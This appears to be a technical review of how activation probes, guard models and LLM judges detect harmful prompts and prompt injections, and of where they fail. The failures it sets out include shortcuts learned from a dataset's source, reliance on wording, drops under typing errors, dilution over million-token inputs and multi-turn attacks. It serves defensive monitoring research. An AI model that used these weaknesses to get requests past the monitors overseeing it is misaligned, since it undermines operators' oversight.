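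The judge's results depended heavily on the prompt. In a separate test of four prompts, its recall on indirect injections ranged from 11% to 93%. The prompt with the highest recall gave the model the role of a security analyst and produced a false positive rate of 18.9% overall and 91.1% on benign emails from BIPIA. With three worked examples in the prompt, the judge caught 46.0% of the injections at a false positive rate of 3.5%, while the probe caught 68.2% at a false positive rate of 3.4%. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B, is small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model might well do better.

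Text classifiers can also do well on familiar benchmarks and badly on others. In an independent study, *Passing the Test You Trained On*, Liu (2026) tested fifteen released detectors of prompt injection. At a false positive rate of 1%, a detector called PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, the best result of any detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agents that use tools for tasks such as banking and email. PIGuard's training data had included 1,116 full inputs from BIPIA. Across all the detectors Liu tested, rankings on the two benchmarks were almost unrelated (a rank correlation of 0.01, where 1 would mean the same order).

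### Looking for shortcuts in the probe's weights

To find out what the probes had learned, Fomin trained some of them on the features of a sparse autoencoder instead of the activations themselves. These features are easier to interpret than the numbers in an activation vector, because each ideally corresponds to one concept. For every feature, Fomin checked how much of the probe's weight survived when each dataset was absent from training. If wⱼ is the weight of feature j in the probe trained on everything and wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ its weight in the probe trained without dataset i, the retention score is

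rⱼ = minᵢ ( wⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / wⱼ )

Here is an example with two features and invented weights.

| | All datasets | Without Enron | Without LLMail | Without Mosscap | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature A | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.1 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| Feature B | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.10 |

Both features have the same weight in the full probe, but most of B's weight comes from Mosscap. Fomin classed a feature as a shortcut if its retention was below 0.5. By this measure, 14 of the 50 features with the largest weights were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%), as were 22 of 50 on Gemma-3-27B (44%).

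These shares depend on the cutoff and on how many features are included. On Llama, 14% of the top 50 features counted as shortcuts at a cutoff of 0.3, and 56% did at 0.7. At a cutoff of 0.5, the share was 25% among the top 20 features and 43% among the top 200. There is no natural cutoff, so the 28% is useful mainly for comparison with other models under the same settings.

A simpler check, comparing how often each feature is active on malicious and benign prompts, would have missed some of these shortcuts. Six of the 14 shortcuts on Llama were active at least 1.5 times as often on malicious prompts as on benign ones, so they looked like good indicators of an attack. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when Jayavibhav was left out.

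A feature with low retention may still be relevant to attacks, however. Mosscap accounted for six shortcuts, more than any other dataset, but it also supplied nearly all the examples of password extraction. A feature that correctly detected attempts to extract a password would therefore lose much of its weight without Mosscap, just as a feature that detected Mosscap's standing instruction would. The score measures how much a feature depends on a dataset, and someone still has to examine the feature to find out why.

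Fomin also trained a classifier to name the source dataset. It was right 96.6% of the time using the autoencoder features and 89.1% using the final layer's activations. Random guessing among the 18 datasets would be right 5.6% of the time. The source dataset is therefore easy to identify from either input, and a probe could use it as a shortcut, but these results do not show how much the malicious-prompt probes did so.

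### Seven remedies that did not work

Researchers have developed methods to make classifiers ignore the source of their data. Fomin tried seven interventions, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B.

| Remedy | Change in held-out performance (points) |
|---|---|
| Penalise internal features that reveal the source (domain-adversarial training) | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the source | −1.75 |
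| Weight samples by the inverse of dataset size | −1.0 |
| Weight samples by the inverse square root of dataset size | −0.5 |
| Balance the kinds of attack | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and benign samples | 0.0 to −0.1 |
| Set shortcut features to zero (Gemma) | +0.7 |

All of these changes are much smaller than the gap of at least 8 points. Fomin did not try every setting, and the results of domain-adversarial training varied too much between runs to rule out a better version.

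Methods that hide which dataset an item came from are likely to remove information about its label too. If such a method worked perfectly, the processed activations for Enron emails and Mosscap attacks would have the same distribution, and no probe could tell them apart. About 61% of the samples in the collection come from datasets with a single class, so removing every trace of the source would also remove the information needed to label most of the data.

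The second row of the table shows a milder version of this problem. The 16 directions that identified the source contained 9.2% of the magnitude of the probe's weight vector, compared with an expected 0.4% for 16 random directions. Removing them raised accuracy on LLMail by 21.4 points but lowered it on InjecAgent by 34.4. Removing 16 random directions had almost no effect.

A later method had more success. *Prompted to Discriminate* (David and Fomin, 2026) added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, then applied the probe to the activation at the end of that instruction. This raised the average AUC on held-out datasets by three to four points on Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-4-12B. The method worked about as well when the instruction named the classes "A" and "B" as when it called them "malicious" and "benign", so the request to classify seems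 to matter more than the definition of an attack. The gain on a Qwen model was under one point, and the paper does not claim to eliminate the gap.

### Do shortcuts cause the gap?

Removing the 14 shortcut features on Llama did not improve the average AUC on the mixed datasets, which went from 0.867 to 0.866. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts cause the gap, and suggests that other features compensate for the missing ones. That is plausible, since many of the autoencoder's 131,072 features could carry the same information about the source. But the AUC would also have stayed about the same if the shortcuts had little to do with the gap.

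Another explanation is that each held-out dataset contains kinds of attack that the other datasets do not. Fomin tested this by holding out every dataset of one kind at once. For harmful requests, accuracy fell from 71.1% with one dataset held out to 44.6% with both held out, so training on the same kind of attack clearly helped. For indirect injections, accuracy fell only from 62.3% to 61.6%, so training on other injection datasets barely helped the probe detect attacks in a new one. On LLMail, accuracy was 9.9 points higher when the other injection datasets were also held out.

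Results also differed greatly within one kind of attack. The probe caught 90.8% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and 42.8% of those in HarmBench. Fomin attributes such differences largely to formatting, style and structure, but HarmBench may simply be harder. Some of its requests come with additional context. Fomin compared accuracy with and without a dataset in training for six datasets, but HarmBench was not one of them.

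The leave-one-dataset-out test changes the topic, wording, format, kind of attack and labelling rules at once, so it cannot show which of these changes matters. Separating their effects requires experiments that change one thing at a time. In *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026), for example, the median AUC of probes fell from 0.99 to 0.87 when the benign examples were copies of the attacked conversations without the attack.

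### Public datasets and real traffic

A held-out public dataset only approximates deployment data, and the error can go in either direction. Fomin warns that the test understates the gap when the datasets were made in similar ways. In the collection, 10.5% of items, all benign prompts, had exact copies in another dataset, so the probe had already seen some of the held-out prompts. The test can also be too pessimistic. For example, a probe's recall on Mosscap's password-extraction prompts matters little to a company whose chatbot has no password to protect.

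Collections of real conversations differ from one another too. *Dataset Signatures in Human-LLM Interactions and User Modeling* (2026) describes a linear classifier that identified which of three such collections a conversation came from. It was right 72.5% of the time without using the chatbot's replies, compared with 33.3% for guessing. One company's traffic is therefore likely to differ from public conversations as well as from benchmark prompts.

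Other vendors have started to use the test. Goehausen and Sousa (2026), in *Gate AI*, run it on 16 public benchmarks whenever they evaluate a new release of their detector. The average result is of limited use to an operator, though, because the detector's error rate depends heavily on which dataset the operator's traffic resembles. In the larger collection of David and colleagues, the linear probe had a false positive rate of 0.2% on the Dolly instructions and 99.6% on APIGen-MT, a set of benign conversations in which the model uses tools. The probe had seen neither dataset in training.

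## Wording and format learned in place of the target

A controlled edit, unlike a new dataset, changes one property of a text and keeps the rest, so any change in the verdict must come from that property. To test a classifier of harmful requests, the tester can change a request's meaning while keeping most of its wording, for example by turning "How to make a bomb" into "How to make a bread", and the verdict should change. If the tester instead rephrases the request without changing its meaning, the verdict should stay the same. A classifier that has learned to recognise a style of question may fail both tests even if its benchmark score is almost perfect.

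The bread example comes from *False Sense of Security*, in which Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used such edits on probes for malicious prompts.

### Probes trained on two datasets

The probes used the last-layer activation of each prompt's last token, in seven open models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one dataset of benign prompts and one of malicious prompts, with at most about 500 examples from each. Accuracy was above 98% for every combination on the 20% of the data held out for testing.

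Wang and colleagues then tested some of the probes on datasets that were not used to train them. The benign training examples came from Alpaca, a set of ordinary instructions, and the malicious ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions. The ranges below cover the seven models.

| Malicious training set | Accuracy, familiar data | False positives, Dolly | Recall, HarmBench | Recall, AdvBench |
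|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTailsEval | 99.2–100% | 12.4–20.8% | 10.5–30.5% | 12.1–43.4% |
| ForbiddenQuestions | 98.8–99.4% | 4.8–11.0% | 0.0–7.5% | 0.4–15.2% |

A badly placed threshold can't explain all of these results, though it can produce low recall. In 9 of the 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's harmless prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A probe that still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones would flag a larger share of HarmBench than of Dolly at any threshold.

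One possible reason is that the training sets differed in form as well as content. Alpaca consists mostly of commands, and ForbiddenQuestions of questions. A probe that learned to flag questions would be right on most of this data, but it would flag a harmless question from Dolly and pass a harmful command from AdvBench. Telling the training sets apart takes little understanding, since on three of the models, probes at the first layer, where the model has barely begun to process the text, were 94% to 98% accurate on familiar data.

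### Counting words

As a baseline, Wang and colleagues replaced the probe with a program that only counts words or short runs of words. It is a naive Bayes classifier. If n_w is the number of times word w appears in a prompt, the score is

score = log [P(malicious) / P(benign)] + Σ_w n_w log [P(w | malicious) / P(w | benign)]

P(w | malicious) is the word's share of all the words in the malicious training prompts. If "steal" accounts for one word in 1,000 in those prompts and one in 100,000 in the benign prompts, each occurrence multiplies the odds that a prompt is malicious by 100, regardless of context. With single words or pairs of words, the program's accuracy ranged from 84% to 100% on the same combinations of datasets, and was mostly above 95%.

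Vocabulary alone is therefore almost enough to pass these benchmarks. The probes may still have used other information, because two classifiers can reach the same verdicts using different information, and Wang and colleagues compared them only on familiar data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) uses other data to compare probes for harmful requests with a baseline that uses only the words of the prompt. The probes did clearly better on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. They seem to detect something beyond vocabulary, though how much depends on the test.

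### Harmless rewrites

Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful terms in four malicious datasets with harmless ones, keeping the rest of the wording, the grammar and the length. They trained probes on the original malicious prompts, with either Alpaca or Dolly as the benign examples, then tested them on the rewrites. A correct probe would call every rewrite benign, but across three models the probes did so for only 8% to 37% of them.

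GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless rewrites to change their sentence structure, and the probes' accuracy recovered. These results are for probes whose benign examples came from Alpaca.

| Monitored model | Malicious dataset | Original test data | Harmless, original phrasing | Harmless, new phrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | AdvBench | 99.0% | 24.4% | 82.7% |
| Gemma-3-4B | HarmBench | 98.6% | 24.5% | 90.5% |
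| Llama-3.1-8B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 20.6% | 96.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | HarmBench | 99.3% | 21.0% | 98.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | AdvBench | 99.5% | 26.4% | 99.8% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | HarmBench | 99.5% | 36.5% | 100.0% |

The false alarms on the rewrites are good evidence that phrasing influenced the verdicts, although the test was hard. The rewrites came from the same datasets as the probe's positive examples, so many were probably near-copies of prompts it had learned to flag. Some may also have been odd texts, because the instructions asked GPT-4o for replacements that looked or sounded like the original words, and gave "lauder clothes" for "launder money" as one example.

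The recovery after paraphrasing is weaker evidence. Similar probes classified most of HarmBench and AdvBench as benign when those datasets were unfamiliar, and a probe that classifies unfamiliar phrasing as benign will be right about any harmless paraphrase. Wang and colleagues did not run the test that would settle the question, which is to paraphrase the harmful originals while keeping them harmful. If the probes classified those as benign too, phrasing would clearly outweigh meaning in their classifications.

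One study tested the influence of individual words on probes with XSTest, which includes harmless questions such as "How to kill a Python process". The probes flagged 40% to 80% of these questions. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that only sound harmful.

Adding harmless questions that contain alarming words to the benign examples may only lead a probe to learn some other cue from wording or format. The probes in *The Entanglement Wall* that failed on closely matched requests had separated harmful requests in AdvBench from harmless ones of this kind in XSTest almost perfectly, so they were not simply reacting to alarming words.

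### How much depends on the training data

Wang and colleagues conclude that learning superficial patterns is inherent to probing. They found the same failure with logistic regression and a small neural network, which classified only about 23% to 30% of the harmless rewrites correctly. But all these classifiers were trained on one benign and one malicious dataset. Since each label came from a single dataset, any difference between the two datasets could predict the label, and nothing in the examples marked harm, rather than sentence form, as the difference to learn. The experiments show what probes learn from such a pair of datasets, but they don't establish a limit on probes in general.

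Results from broader training data support the narrower reading. In a leave-one-dataset-out test, David and colleagues trained a linear probe on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, using 28 datasets at a time.

| Training data | Recall, AdvBench | Recall, HarmBench | False positives, Dolly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 15.2% | 7.5% | 5.8% |
| Alpaca and BeaverTailsEval | 41.7% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
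| 28 datasets | 96.0% | 43.0% | 0.2% |

The broader probe caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms, so a different threshold can't account for the improvement. It still missed more than half of HarmBench. AdvBench and HarmBench resemble each other, and each was in the training data when the other was left out. That probably helped, since Fomin's probe did much worse on harmful requests when both were left out. Training on more datasets makes it harder for a probe to rely on the quirks of any one, though Fomin's shortcut features suggest it still can.

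### Typing errors

Typing errors change a prompt's wording but usually not its meaning. David and colleagues made up to five small edits to each test prompt, changing 3.3 characters on average. The edits included a letter in the last word swapped for one next to it on the keyboard, a misplaced capital, and a full stop in place of a question mark. At a threshold reset in each condition to give 1% false positives, the linear probe's recall fell from 97.4% on clean prompts to 85.4% on edited ones. Its AUC fell only from 0.998 to 0.993.

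Claude Sonnet 4.5 was used to check that the edits had preserved the meaning, by comparing three models' replies to the original and edited versions of 100 prompts. It judged that the model had understood the request the same way in 96% to 100% of cases, depending on the model and the class of prompt. For example, Llama still answered "Paris" when asked for the capital of "Crance", although the edit had rotated the activation at the end of the message by 44 degrees.

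The damage depends on which tokens the probe reads. A mistyped letter rotated the activation at its own token by 43 to 56 degrees on average, but the effect fell to less than 15% of that size within about ten tokens. This probe read only the end of the message, so a late error affected it most. A small neural network reading the same token lost 12.5 points of recall, which suggests that a more flexible classifier does not help. Three designs that combined all the tokens lost at most 0.5 points, although one of them lost 16.8 points when every second word contained an error.

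Developers can also keep the simple probe and change how it is trained or where it reads the activation. Training it on prompts with random typing errors reduced the loss from 12 points to 3.7. Adding a fixed text of about 30 tokens after the user's message, and reading the activation at the end of that text, reduced the loss to 0.6 points.

Typing errors reduced the probe's recall, but the loss was small compared with the effect of an unfamiliar dataset. On seven mixed datasets, each left out of training in turn, average recall at a 1% false positive rate was 38.9% on clean prompts and 35.4% on prompts with typing errors. David and colleagues do not claim that their combination of errors matches what real users type.

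### Asking the model to classify the prompt

A language model may be able to recognise harm even when a probe on its activations does not. Wang and colleagues asked three of their models directly whether prompts were safe, and the models were right on 96.5% to 100% of the prompts in each of four datasets, including HarmBench and AdvBench, where the probes had done badly. However, developers may have used those well-known benchmarks in safety training, and Wang and colleagues did not test the models this way on the harmless rewrites or XSTest.

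David and Fomin added an instruction after the user's message asking the model to judge it. They reasoned that if a model can judge a prompt when asked, asking may make the answer easier to find in its activations. To find out which part of the instruction helped, they also tried other additions: an unrelated fact about the ocean, a request to read the message carefully, and requests to classify the message by an unrelated criterion, as "A" or "B", or as "malicious" or "benign".

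The evaluation used 13 benchmarks, nine of which contained malicious prompts. David and Fomin left out each dataset in turn and ranked its malicious prompts against one shared pool of benign prompts. On Llama, the ocean fact and the request to read carefully lowered the average AUC by 0.1 and 0.4 points respectively, while the "A"/"B" and "malicious"/"benign" instructions each raised it by nearly four. On Gemma, even the ocean fact added 1.3 points, so part of the gain came from having any text after the message. The "malicious"/"benign" instruction improved the AUC in 22 of the 27 combinations of model and dataset.

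The class names made little difference to AUC, but they affected recall at a strict threshold. The table gives average recall on the nine held-out datasets at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Monitored model | No instruction | "A" or "B" | "Malicious" or "benign" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 31% | 22% | 51% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 18% | 35% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 30% | 34% | 35% |

On Llama, the instruction with "A" and "B" improved the overall ranking but lowered the probe's recall at a strict threshold. David and Fomin warn that recall at a single strict threshold is noisy, but on Llama and Gemma the named classes beat "A" and "B" on all nine datasets. The named classes also improved recall on HarmBench, from 24.2% to 44.8% on Llama, which still leaves more than half of the harmful requests undetected.

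David and Fomin present the "A"/"B" result as a partial answer to Wang and colleagues. They argue that trigger words did not cause the gain, because the ranking improved without any attack vocabulary in the instruction. But the user's message still contains alarming words, and the instruction may make those easier for the probe to detect. David and Fomin do not claim that the probe recognises harmfulness itself. A more direct test would take a probe with broad training data and the added instruction and run it on the harmless rewrites.

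### A task where wording gives no clue

Another way to test whether probes can learn the intended target is to design training data in which wording cannot predict the label. Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) did this in *Legible Failures* with an artificial memory task. Each prompt pairs eight nouns with eight action words, adds a block of random tokens, and asks which action belongs to one of the nouns. They drew new pairs for every prompt, so a noun's identity does not predict its action.

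To check that the probe recovered the correct action from the model's activations, and not just any action in the list, Ravulapalli and colleagues kept the list fixed and asked about each noun in turn. This changes the meaning but almost none of the wording. Across 16 models, the probe named the right action about 50% of the time on average, compared with 12.5% for a probe that ignored the question.

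They then used the probe to detect the model's mistakes. The score was the probe's confidence, made negative if the probe and the model disagreed. On six models, they trained the probe once and tested it without retraining on new nouns and actions, new filler prose, or a different amount of filler. Under each shift, and on all six models, the score separated right answers from wrong ones better than the model's own confidence did. The average advantage was 0.100 in AUC, slightly below the 0.120 without a shift. When they combined two shifts, the advantage remained on five models and turned negative on the sixth, which had the smallest advantage to begin with.

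A probe can stay useful when vocabulary and surrounding text change if its training examples rule out incidental clues. But its advantage is measured against the model's confidence, so if that confidence became less informative under a shift, the probe could have become less accurate and kept the same advantage. The task also has one-word answers that are right or wrong by construction, and no comparable procedure exists for generating harmful requests free of all incidental clues.

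### Guard models on public and new prompts

Guard models can also depend on familiar wording, and their developers often do not publish all the training data. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) compared guard models' accuracy on 1,300 prompts from public datasets with their accuracy on 145 new prompts. Qwen3Guard-8B was the most accurate on the public prompts but had the largest drop on the new ones, 57.2 percentage points. The smallest drop among the nine models compared was 6.5 points.

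The two sets also contain different shares of harmful prompts, which affects accuracy. About 500 of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only 10 of the new ones. The last two columns of the table give estimated recall on the harmful prompts alone, calculated from Young's figures on the assumption that each model recognised harmless prompts equally well in both sets.

| Guard model | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Drop (points) | Estimated recall, public | Estimated recall, new |
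|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 57.2 | 91% | 30% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 45.6 | 84% | 38% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 37.9 | 83% | 44% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 26.2 | 22% | 19% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 6.5 | 50% | 49% |

Llama Guard's drop of 26 points comes almost entirely from the different mix of prompts. It called most prompts safe, which is usually wrong once the share of harmless prompts falls close to zero. Qwen3Guard did get worse at detecting harmful prompts, since its estimated recall fell by about 60 points, far more than the margin of error of about eight points for a sample of 145.

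Young suggests that benchmark contamination may explain the worse results on the new prompts. A benchmark is contaminated for a model if its test items were in the model's training data, so the model may have memorized the answers. But Young also made the new prompts subtler than the public ones and placed the requests in plausible professional settings. Even a model that had never seen the public prompts would probably have done worse on the new ones. The comparison therefore cannot separate the effect of contamination from that of harder prompts, and Young acknowledges that it does not prove contamination.

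To tell whether contamination or the subtlety of Young's prompts explains Qwen3Guard's drop in recall, a tester would need new prompts that are no harder than the public benchmark's. These could keep the benchmark's style and topics. If Qwen3Guard still caught about 90% of them, subtlety would be the better explanation. If recall fell sharply, contamination would be more likely. The tester could also reword the public prompts without changing their meaning. A model that handled the new prompts well but failed on the reworded ones would be relying on the benchmark's style, as the probes of Wang and colleagues seem to have done.

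## Long inputs, conversations and tool use

Most benchmark prompts are no longer than a paragraph. In deployment, people paste in whole codebases, hold long conversations and let the model operate other software. A request for help with an attack may have the same wording as in the benchmark but make up a tiny part of the input. It may also emerge over several messages or take the form of a command.

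### From token scores to one score

A probe that scores every token needs a rule for combining the scores, and this rule determines how the probe responds to length. Suppose 20 tokens of an attack request score +5 each, all other tokens score −1, and the threshold is 0. In a prompt of 100 tokens, the average is

(20 × 5 − 80 × 1) / 100 = +0.2

and the probe raises an alarm. In a prompt of 10,000 tokens, the average is (100 − 9,980) / 10,000, or about −0.99, and it doesn't, even though the attack tokens score as high as before. The average reaches zero at just 120 tokens. A lower threshold would not help much, because it would have to lie between −0.99 and the −1 of a completely harmless text, and real harmless texts vary by far more than that.

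Taking a maximum avoids this dilution. If the probe averages each run of 10 neighbouring tokens and keeps the highest average, the attack scores +5 in an input of any length, as long as at least 10 of its tokens are adjacent. But adding text can only raise a maximum, so every extra window is another chance of a false alarm. If a harmless window exceeds the threshold with probability p, and windows are independent, the probability of a false alarm over k windows is

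1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

With p at one in a million, this is 0.001% for 100 tokens (10 separate windows), 0.1% for 10,000 tokens (1,000 windows) and 9.5% for a million tokens (100,000 windows). These figures are only illustrative, because real windows overlap and resemble their neighbours. Still, a threshold chosen on short inputs can fail on long ones under either rule, because averaging tends to miss attacks and taking a maximum tends to raise false alarms.

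### How the Gemini study separated its data

Kramár and colleagues trained probes on activations from the middle layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The training inputs were all short, but some test inputs were close to the model's limit of about a million tokens.

| Data | Training | Validation | Test | Error weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts | yes | yes | yes | 50 |
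| Ordinary long prompts | no | no | yes | 50 |
| Harmless short security questions | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Harmless security conversations | yes | no | yes | 2 |
| Short attacks | yes | yes | yes | 5 |
| Attack conversations | yes | no | yes | 5 |
| Long attacks | no | no | yes | 5 |

The test data also included two sets of adversarial prompts. Of the 3,175 training examples in the published breakdown, 1,928 were short attacks, 1,206 were ordinary short prompts and only 41 were attack conversations. The breakdown has no separate count for the harmless security examples.

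Kramár and colleagues used validation data to choose each probe's threshold, and deliberately made that data different from the test data. Ordinary prompts came from one Google product in training and from another in validation and testing. None of the validation prompts were about programming and all of the test prompts were, so each probe had to distinguish attacks from ordinary code at a threshold chosen without any examples of ordinary code.

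If eᵢ is the error rate on dataset i and wᵢ its weight, the overall error is

error = Σᵢ wᵢeᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

False positives on ordinary prompts count ten times as much as missed attacks, because attacks are rare in real traffic. False positives on security questions count least, because the developers could accept some. The researchers trained each probe design from 100 random starting points and kept the version with the lowest validation error.

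The long inputs were partly synthetic. To make the ordinary ones, the researchers took real coding requests, had Gemini name related public code repositories, and put the code from those repositories before or after the request. These inputs averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The researchers made the long attacks in a similar way, with the harmful request at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

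### Four alternatives to the average

The simplest alternative keeps the linear probe but changes how it combines scores in use. If sⱼ is the score of token j, the probe computes a running average that gives recent tokens more weight,

Eⱼ = 0.5 sⱼ + 0.5 Eⱼ₋₁

and takes its highest value. The other designs first pass each activation through a small neural network, which turns it into a shorter vector yⱼ.

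An attention probe learns which tokens to weight most heavily. It has a query vector q, which sets the weights, and a value vector v, which sets the scores:

score = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)

Each such pair of vectors is called a head, and a probe with several heads adds up their scores. Attention reduces dilution, but a long enough input still dilutes the score. If each attack token in the earlier example had 20 times the weight of any other token, the score would be about +4.0 at 100 tokens and −0.77 at 10,000. It would fall below zero at about 2,000 tokens instead of 120.

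The MultiMax probe replaces the weighted average with the highest value for each head h:

score = Σₕ maxⱼ (vₕ·yⱼ)

The rolling-window probe combines both ideas. It computes the attention-weighted average within every window of 10 tokens and takes the maximum over all windows. For one head, the average for the window ending at token t is

aₜ = Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σⱼ exp(q·yⱼ), for j from t − 9 to t

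and the score is maxₜ aₜ. One very high token no longer decides the result alone unless the probe gives it most of the weight in its window.

Kramár and colleagues also used AlphaEvolve, a Google system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites programs and builds on the best ones. It tried about 2,500 probe designs and arrived at versions of MultiMax without being given that design. The search used some long inputs to choose which designs to keep, which gave its final design an advantage the others lacked, although the probe itself was trained only on shorter data.

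### Results on long inputs

All figures below are percentages, and lower is better in every column.

| Classifier | Missed long attacks | False positives, long ordinary prompts | Missed attack conversations | False positives, harmless conversations | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, average | 99.13 | 0.5 | 63.32 | 8.20 | 6.18 |
| Linear, highest running average | 1.73 | 13.55 | 5.41 | 75.41 | 8.63 |
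| Attention | 87.88 | 0.0 | 35.91 | 3.28 | 3.53 |
| Attention, also trained on long inputs | 1.34 | 1.17 | 29.34 | 4.92 | 2.38 |
| MultiMax | 0.4 | 7.76 | 30.50 | 3.28 | 5.35 |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 0.0 | 82.14 | 20.85 | 9.84 | 38.14 |
| Rolling window (selected) | 3.03 | 1.23 | 26.25 | 11.48 | 2.64 |
| Rolling window, MultiMax rule in use | 1.73 | 1.85 | 22.01 | 11.48 | 2.50 |
| AlphaEvolve | 4.76 | 1.72 | 32.05 | 6.56 | 2.53 |
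| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 55.41 | 0.2 | 27.41 | 14.75 | 3.71 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.06 | 0.7 | 13.51 | 19.67 | 2.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.42 | 0.2 | 20.85 | 13.11 | 2.21 |

The averaging probe missed 13.7% of short attacks and nearly all long ones. The attention probe missed 10.0% of short attacks and 87.9% of long ones. Kramár and colleagues say they introduced MultiMax because attention raises too many false alarms on long inputs, but in their results the attention probe raised none on long ordinary prompts. It missed long attacks instead, as expected from dilution.

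Taking a maximum allowed probes to detect the long attacks, but in some cases it also produced many false positives. The MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts, compared with 1.1% of ordinary short ones. An operator who tested it only on short inputs would have had little warning of this. The selected rolling-window probe balanced the two kinds of error much better, missing 3.0% of long attacks and flagging 1.2% of ordinary long prompts.

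A developer relying on ordinary benchmarks could have chosen the wrong design. When Kramár and colleagues compared their probes on public datasets with no shift between training and testing, the plain attention probe was among the best. In the same comparison, their linear probe had a median AUC of 0.814, against 0.944 for a logistic regression from earlier work, which suggests that it was weaker than it needed to be. They attribute the difference to training settings chosen for larger probes. Better training might have improved the linear probe's results on short attacks, but it would not remove the dilution from averaging.

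After training on long inputs, the attention probe missed 1.3% of long attacks, down from 87.9%. But training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens did not fit in the processors' memory. AlphaEvolve's design had nearly the same weighted error without this expense. Developers who want to retrain probes often will probably find it more practical to change the combining rule than to train on long inputs.

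These tests used short attacks of fewer than 10,000 tokens and long inputs of hundreds of thousands, so it is unclear how much each probe's performance drops at lengths in between. A single request among unrelated repositories is also close to the worst case for a probe that averages over the input. That probe would more easily catch an attack discussed throughout a long input. However, real codebases that contain security tools might cause more false alarms than these repositories did.

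### Conversations that change direction

In the attack conversations, early messages were harmless or ambiguous, and the malicious purpose became clear only later. The harmless conversations also developed over several messages but never became malicious. Both sets were synthetic, and the researchers made the harmless training examples by joining single requests.

The selected probe missed 26% of attack conversations, three times its miss rate on short attacks. Length alone cannot explain this, because the same probe missed only 3% of attacks in far longer inputs. Those inputs contained the complete harmful request in one place, whereas each message in a conversation may look acceptable and only the combination reveals the purpose. A probe that processes 10 tokens at a time can still detect such an attack if the activations of later tokens carry enough information about earlier messages,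 but they seem to have done so less reliably. The probe was also trained on only 41 attack conversations.

The highest running average caught about 95% of attack conversations, the best result in the table, but it also flagged 75% of harmless ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed half as many attacks as the selected probe but flagged 20% of harmless conversations, compared with the probe's 11%. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 61 harmless conversations, which would mean 12 false alarms for Flash and 7 for the probe. Those counts are too small to say with confidence which has the lower false alarm rate.

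### Did a probe beat the language models?

In Kramár and colleagues' results table, the rolling-window probe with the MultiMax rule has a weighted error of 2.50%, lower than Flash-Lite's 3.71% but higher than Flash's 2.04% and Pro's 2.21%. This contradicts their statement that the probe outperforms all the language models. Elsewhere they describe the best probes as comparable to Flash and Pro, which is closer to what the table supports.

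Applying the stated weights to all nine published error rates, including those for adversarial prompts, gives weighted errors of about 3.1% for Flash, 3.6% for the probe and 4.1% for Pro. These don't match the published totals, which must come from a somewhat different calculation, but Flash has the lowest error in both sets.

The ranking also depends on how heavily the metric weights missed attacks. An earlier version gave them a weight of 1 instead of 5. Under that version, the selected probe had an error of 0.88%, against 0.94% for Pro and 1.32% for Flash. But the plain attention probe matched Pro's 0.94% while missing 92% of long attacks. A weighted average can hide a severe failure on one kind of input, so an operator also needs the separate error rates.

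The margins of error are wide. The 95% intervals for probes show how much the result might change if the researchers trained another 100 versions and again kept the best. They understate the uncertainty because they leave out the error from the limited number of test items, which is the only error the language models' intervals reflect. In repeated resampling, the selected probe beat AlphaEvolve's design 51% of the time, so the study gives no reason to prefer either one, though both clearly outperformed simple averaging.

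The stronger argument for probes is that they cost less to run. Kramár and colleagues estimate that the selected probe is more than 10,000 times cheaper than a language model that checks every input.

### Passing uncertain cases to a language model

A cascade uses the cheap classifier first and the expensive one only where it is needed. It has two thresholds, t₀ and t₁:

- If the probe's score is at or below t₀, the input counts as harmless.
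- If the score is at or above t₁, the input counts as an attack.
- If the score lies between them, a language model decides.

To find good thresholds, Kramár and colleagues start with a cascade that sends every input to the language model, and sort the inputs by probe score. They then let the probe classify more and more inputs from both ends of the list. At each step, the algorithm chooses the end where using the probe adds the least error per language model call saved. The added error is negative where the probe is right and the language model is wrong, so a cascade can be more accurate than either part alone.

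The best cascade sent about 8% of inputs to Flash according to the main results, but about 3% according to an appendix. Its error was lower than the probe's or Flash's alone. The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one fiftieth of its cost, presumably with thresholds that send fewer inputs to Flash. These results are probably slightly optimistic because the researchers varied the thresholds on the test data. Most of the intervals also overlap.

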